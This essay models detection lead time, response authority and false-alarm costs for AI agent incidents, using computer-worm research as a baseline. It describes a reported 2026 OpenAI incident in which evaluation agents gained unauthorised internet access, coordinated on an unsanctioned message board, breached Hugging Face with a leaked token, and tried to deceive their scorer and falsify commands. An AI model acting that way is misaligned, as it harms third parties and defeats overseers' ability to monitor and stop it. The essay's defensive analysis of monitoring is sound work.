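If harm doubles every T hours, detecting the incident D hours earlier divides the total harm by 2^(D/T). With a doubling time of six hours, detecting it a day earlier divides the harm by 16. With a doubling time of two weeks, as in the earlier example of self-copying AI systems that responders are slow to find, detecting it a day earlier reduces the harm by only 5%. The formula holds while growth is unrestricted, but overstates the benefit once new victims become scarce.

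Computer worms provide the best measurements of this pattern. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares Slammer with Code Red, both of which spread by trying internet addresses at random. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001, with a doubling time of about 37 minutes. Stopping it an hour earlier during its early growth would have cut infections by two-thirds.

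The Slammer worm, released in January 2003, doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It overloaded networks so badly that flights were cancelled and cash machines stopped working, even though it carried no destructive code. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which is quick for human responders. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every computer it could.

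Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet and didn't have to wait for a reply. An AI system that copies a large file of weights can't spread like that. Each copy in Palisade's demonstration took about 54 minutes, even with suitable machines provided.

AI agents that are already running can join an incident much faster, because nobody has to copy weights. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research jointly found that more than 50 of OpenAI's agents posted on the unauthorised message board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July 2026. If "a few" means three or four, the number of participants doubled roughly every 30 to 45 minutes, about as fast as Code Red. The growth was limited because only agents that OpenAI was already running could join.

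### How fast defenders would have to react

In a second study from 2003, *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out how quickly defenders would have to act against such worms. They simulated a worm like Code Red and counted a defence as fully effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours. They ran each case at least 100 times and judged the defence by the 95th percentile of infections, because a few chance infections early on can make an outbreak much worse. After four hours with no defence, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable computers on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile.

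The first defence was a blacklist, which blocks each infected computer after someone detects it. To be fully effective, it had to block each one within 20 minutes. Each infected computer in the simulation tried ten addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable computers, so it found a victim about every 20 minutes. If defenders blocked it sooner, it infected fewer than one other computer on average and the outbreak died out. The same threshold applies to self-copying AI systems.

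The second defence was a filter that recognised the worm's code and blocked it wherever it came from. This worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, six times as long as the blacklist allowed, because one detection was enough to block every copy. Banning an attacker's AI accounts one by one is like the blacklist, while disabling the model they all use is more like the filter. But Moore and colleagues note that a filter would work no better than a blacklist against a worm that changed its code for every victim. AI agents that rewrite their malware could cause a similar problem.

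Faster worms left defenders much less time. To keep infections to 10% when a worm tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes if they used a blacklist, or 18 minutes if they used a filter. If the worm tried 1,000 addresses a second, even a filter had to be in place within 2 minutes.

All these results assume that the defence protects every computer. When only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected 18% of vulnerable computers. Earlier warning can't make up for this gap, because the worm could spread along the few unprotected routes even when the filters reacted in less than a second.

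Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms would have to work automatically and within minutes, because people were far too slow. During the Code Red outbreak, most owners of vulnerable computers took 16 days to fix the flaw.

### Harm with a point of no return

Some harm is hard to undo after a particular moment, such as when a thief finishes copying a model's weights. The lead time, L, is the interval between a warning and that moment. Containment succeeds if it takes no longer than L, and the chance of that is F(L).

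Suppose containment times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 24 hours and σ = 1.5. For a lead time of 6 hours, the natural logarithm of 6 ÷ 24 is −1.39. Dividing by 1.5 gives −0.92, and 18% of a normal distribution lies below that value, so 18% of incidents would be contained within 6 hours. The right-hand column shows the result if the organisation halves its response times, which reduces the median to 12 hours.

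| Lead time | Chance of success | Chance with response times halved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 18% | 32% |
| 30 hours | 56% | 73% |
| 54 hours | 71% | 84% |
| 78 hours | 78% | 89% |

The first extra day of warning adds 38 percentage points, the second adds 15 and the third fewer than 8. The later days help less because most of the quick responses have already succeeded, and the slow ones may need weeks.

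Halving the response time has the same effect as doubling the lead time, because the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two. An extra day of warning therefore helps more than halving the response time when the existing lead time is under 24 hours, and less when it is longer. With 6 hours of lead time, the extra day raises the chance of success to 56%, while halving the response time raises it only to 32%. With 54 hours, the extra day gives 78% and halving the response time gives 84%.

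A forecaster rarely knows the lead time exactly, and using its average can overstate the chance of success. If the lead time is equally likely to be 6 or 54 hours, the chance of success is 44%, the midpoint of 18% for 6 hours and 71% for 54 hours. Putting the average lead time of 30 hours into the formula would give 56%.

If there is a 25% chance that responders would never succeed, every figure in the table falls by a quarter. An organisation can also gain lead time by delaying the point of no return, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its network.

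### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have been early enough?

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach. This is a claim about lead time. The point of no return in this case was 04:38 on 11 July, when private data first left Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible because a monitor would not have needed much subtlety to notice something wrong. In a transcript that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Agents also reasoned openly about trying to deceive the automated scorer. Some tried to falsify their commands, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs its monitors read.

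But OpenAI had monitors like these before the incident and did not run them on the evaluations involved. It tested them on the July transcripts afterwards, and for its wider review it tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew about. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the same settings would have produced. METR and Redwood Research didn't test the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation.

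Even if the claim is right, a day may not be enough. The earlier estimate for a developer stopping its own model, in which one response in four is slow, gives a 66% chance of containment within 24 hours. OpenAI could have had at most about 76 hours of lead time after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, which would raise the chance to 76%. Reducing the share of slow responses to one in ten would raise it slightly more, to 79%, with only 24 hours of lead time.

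OpenAI's staff had in fact received earlier warnings than the one it describes.

| Warning | Lead time before Hugging Face lost data | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A team notices disallowed internet access in late May | About 46 days | Agents kept running |
| An alert on 27 June | 14 days | Staff investigated and let the run continue |
| Responders open a security incident on 5 July | 5 days | They repaired the service, and evaluations resumed |
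| The page that present monitoring would have sent | More than 1 day | Under the new rule, a pause unless staff could rule out a real problem |

The June alert came two weeks before the breach and led responders to the right evaluation. But stopping the run could have helped only if OpenAI had then kept the evaluation closed until it had a working repair, and the July repair held for less than two days.

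### Authority to act

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. If the chance of that is a, the chance of success with lead time L is

a × F(L).

With the same 24-hour median, a lead time of 30 hours, and an even chance that staff act on the warning, the chance of success is 28%. Another day of warning would raise it to 35%. With the lead time still at 30 hours, a 90% chance that staff act would raise it to 50%.

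Staff may fail to act because they misread the evidence or don't know whether they are allowed to stop the work. According to OpenAI's account, the on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run, which suggests that the decision may have been someone else's. An engineer who can only advise has to be confident enough to persuade a colleague, possibly at night, to end a valuable experiment, and a warning about unfamiliar behaviour seldom gives anyone that much confidence.

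OpenAI has since allowed the responders it pages to end the experiments themselves. It is also specifying who can isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart matters because a pause that anyone can lift gains very little time.

A rule that requires a pause unless staff can show the alert is false also shifts the burden of proof. On 27 June, the default was to keep running. If the default is to stop, staff don't need to understand what the agents are doing before they act, so they don't use up the lead time trying to find out.

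### What false alarms cost

If the default response to an alarm is to stop, false alarms do more harm, and when real attacks are rare, most alarms are false. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives an example in which 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector classifies 90% of both attacks and normal traffic correctly. In every 1,000 connections, it flags 9 of the 10 attacks but also 99 harmless connections, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the detector or switch it off.

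SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents checked tens of millions of records of their work over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level. Seven alerts a day is manageable, but a cybersecurity evaluation would probably produce many more, because OpenAI will have told the agent to break into a computer.

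As an invented example on a similar scale, suppose a developer checks 30 million records, 30 of which contain dangerous behaviour. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous records and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. Staff receive 27 real alerts and about 3,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% are real. A monitor that caught every dangerous record would add only three real alerts. One that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 would cut the false alerts to about 300, and about 8% of alerts would then be real. Axelsson also concludes, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

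In the original version of this example, pausing on every alert is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in a real case is at least 112 times the cost of a pause. Pausing one evaluation for half an hour to prevent a break-in at another company may well meet that threshold. Stopping a whole training programme is harder to justify. After the July incident, OpenAI paused a form of training called reinforcement learning on its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

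Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms, because a monitor that reacts to weaker signs will also flag more harmless activity. The next table combines the chances of success above with invented costs. It assumes one real incident a year, a loss of $10 million if containment comes too late, and staff who respond to every alarm.

| Lead time | False alarms a year | Net saving if each costs $20,000 | Net saving if each costs $2,000 |
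|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 30 hours | 10 | $5.4 million | $5.6 million |
| 54 hours | 100 | $5.1 million | $6.9 million |

If each false alarm costs $20,000, the most sensitive monitor's extra day of warning prevents less harm than its extra false alarms cost. If each costs $2,000, that monitor is the best of the three. A developer that can save an agent's work and resume it after a pause loses less money to each false alarm, so it can act on weaker evidence and get more use out of early warnings.

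Responders can also wait for more evidence before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. How long responders can safely wait depends on how the harm grows. OpenAI's rule allows 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false. That delay usually adds little to harm that grows steadily, but it would add about 75% to harm that doubled as fast as Code Red. Slammer would have finished spreading within the 30 minutes.

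### Warning levels

Grading the evidence is one way to decide in advance how strongly to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to track approaching threats. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The indications determine the warning level.

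| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale |

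OpenAI's incident is hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But they acquired resources without permission, tried to conceal their cheating and did measurable harm to another company, which are signs of Level 4. Choosing the level by the test setting would have underestimated the danger. When agents can break out of a test, the access they have gained is a better guide to the level than the setting.

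The levels also don't specify durations, so a planner who knows that the evidence has reached Level 3 can't tell how long it will take to reach Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and the seven weeks between the first sighting in May and the attack on Hugging Face fit that view. But one slow case is weak evidence that the next will be slow, and an incident that doubled every hour could pass through several levels before a committee agreed that it had reached the first.

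Attaching an action to each kind of behaviour is therefore safer than waiting for a general level to rise. OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The activity staff saw in May and June would have met at least one of these triggers weeks before anyone could have shown it was dangerous.
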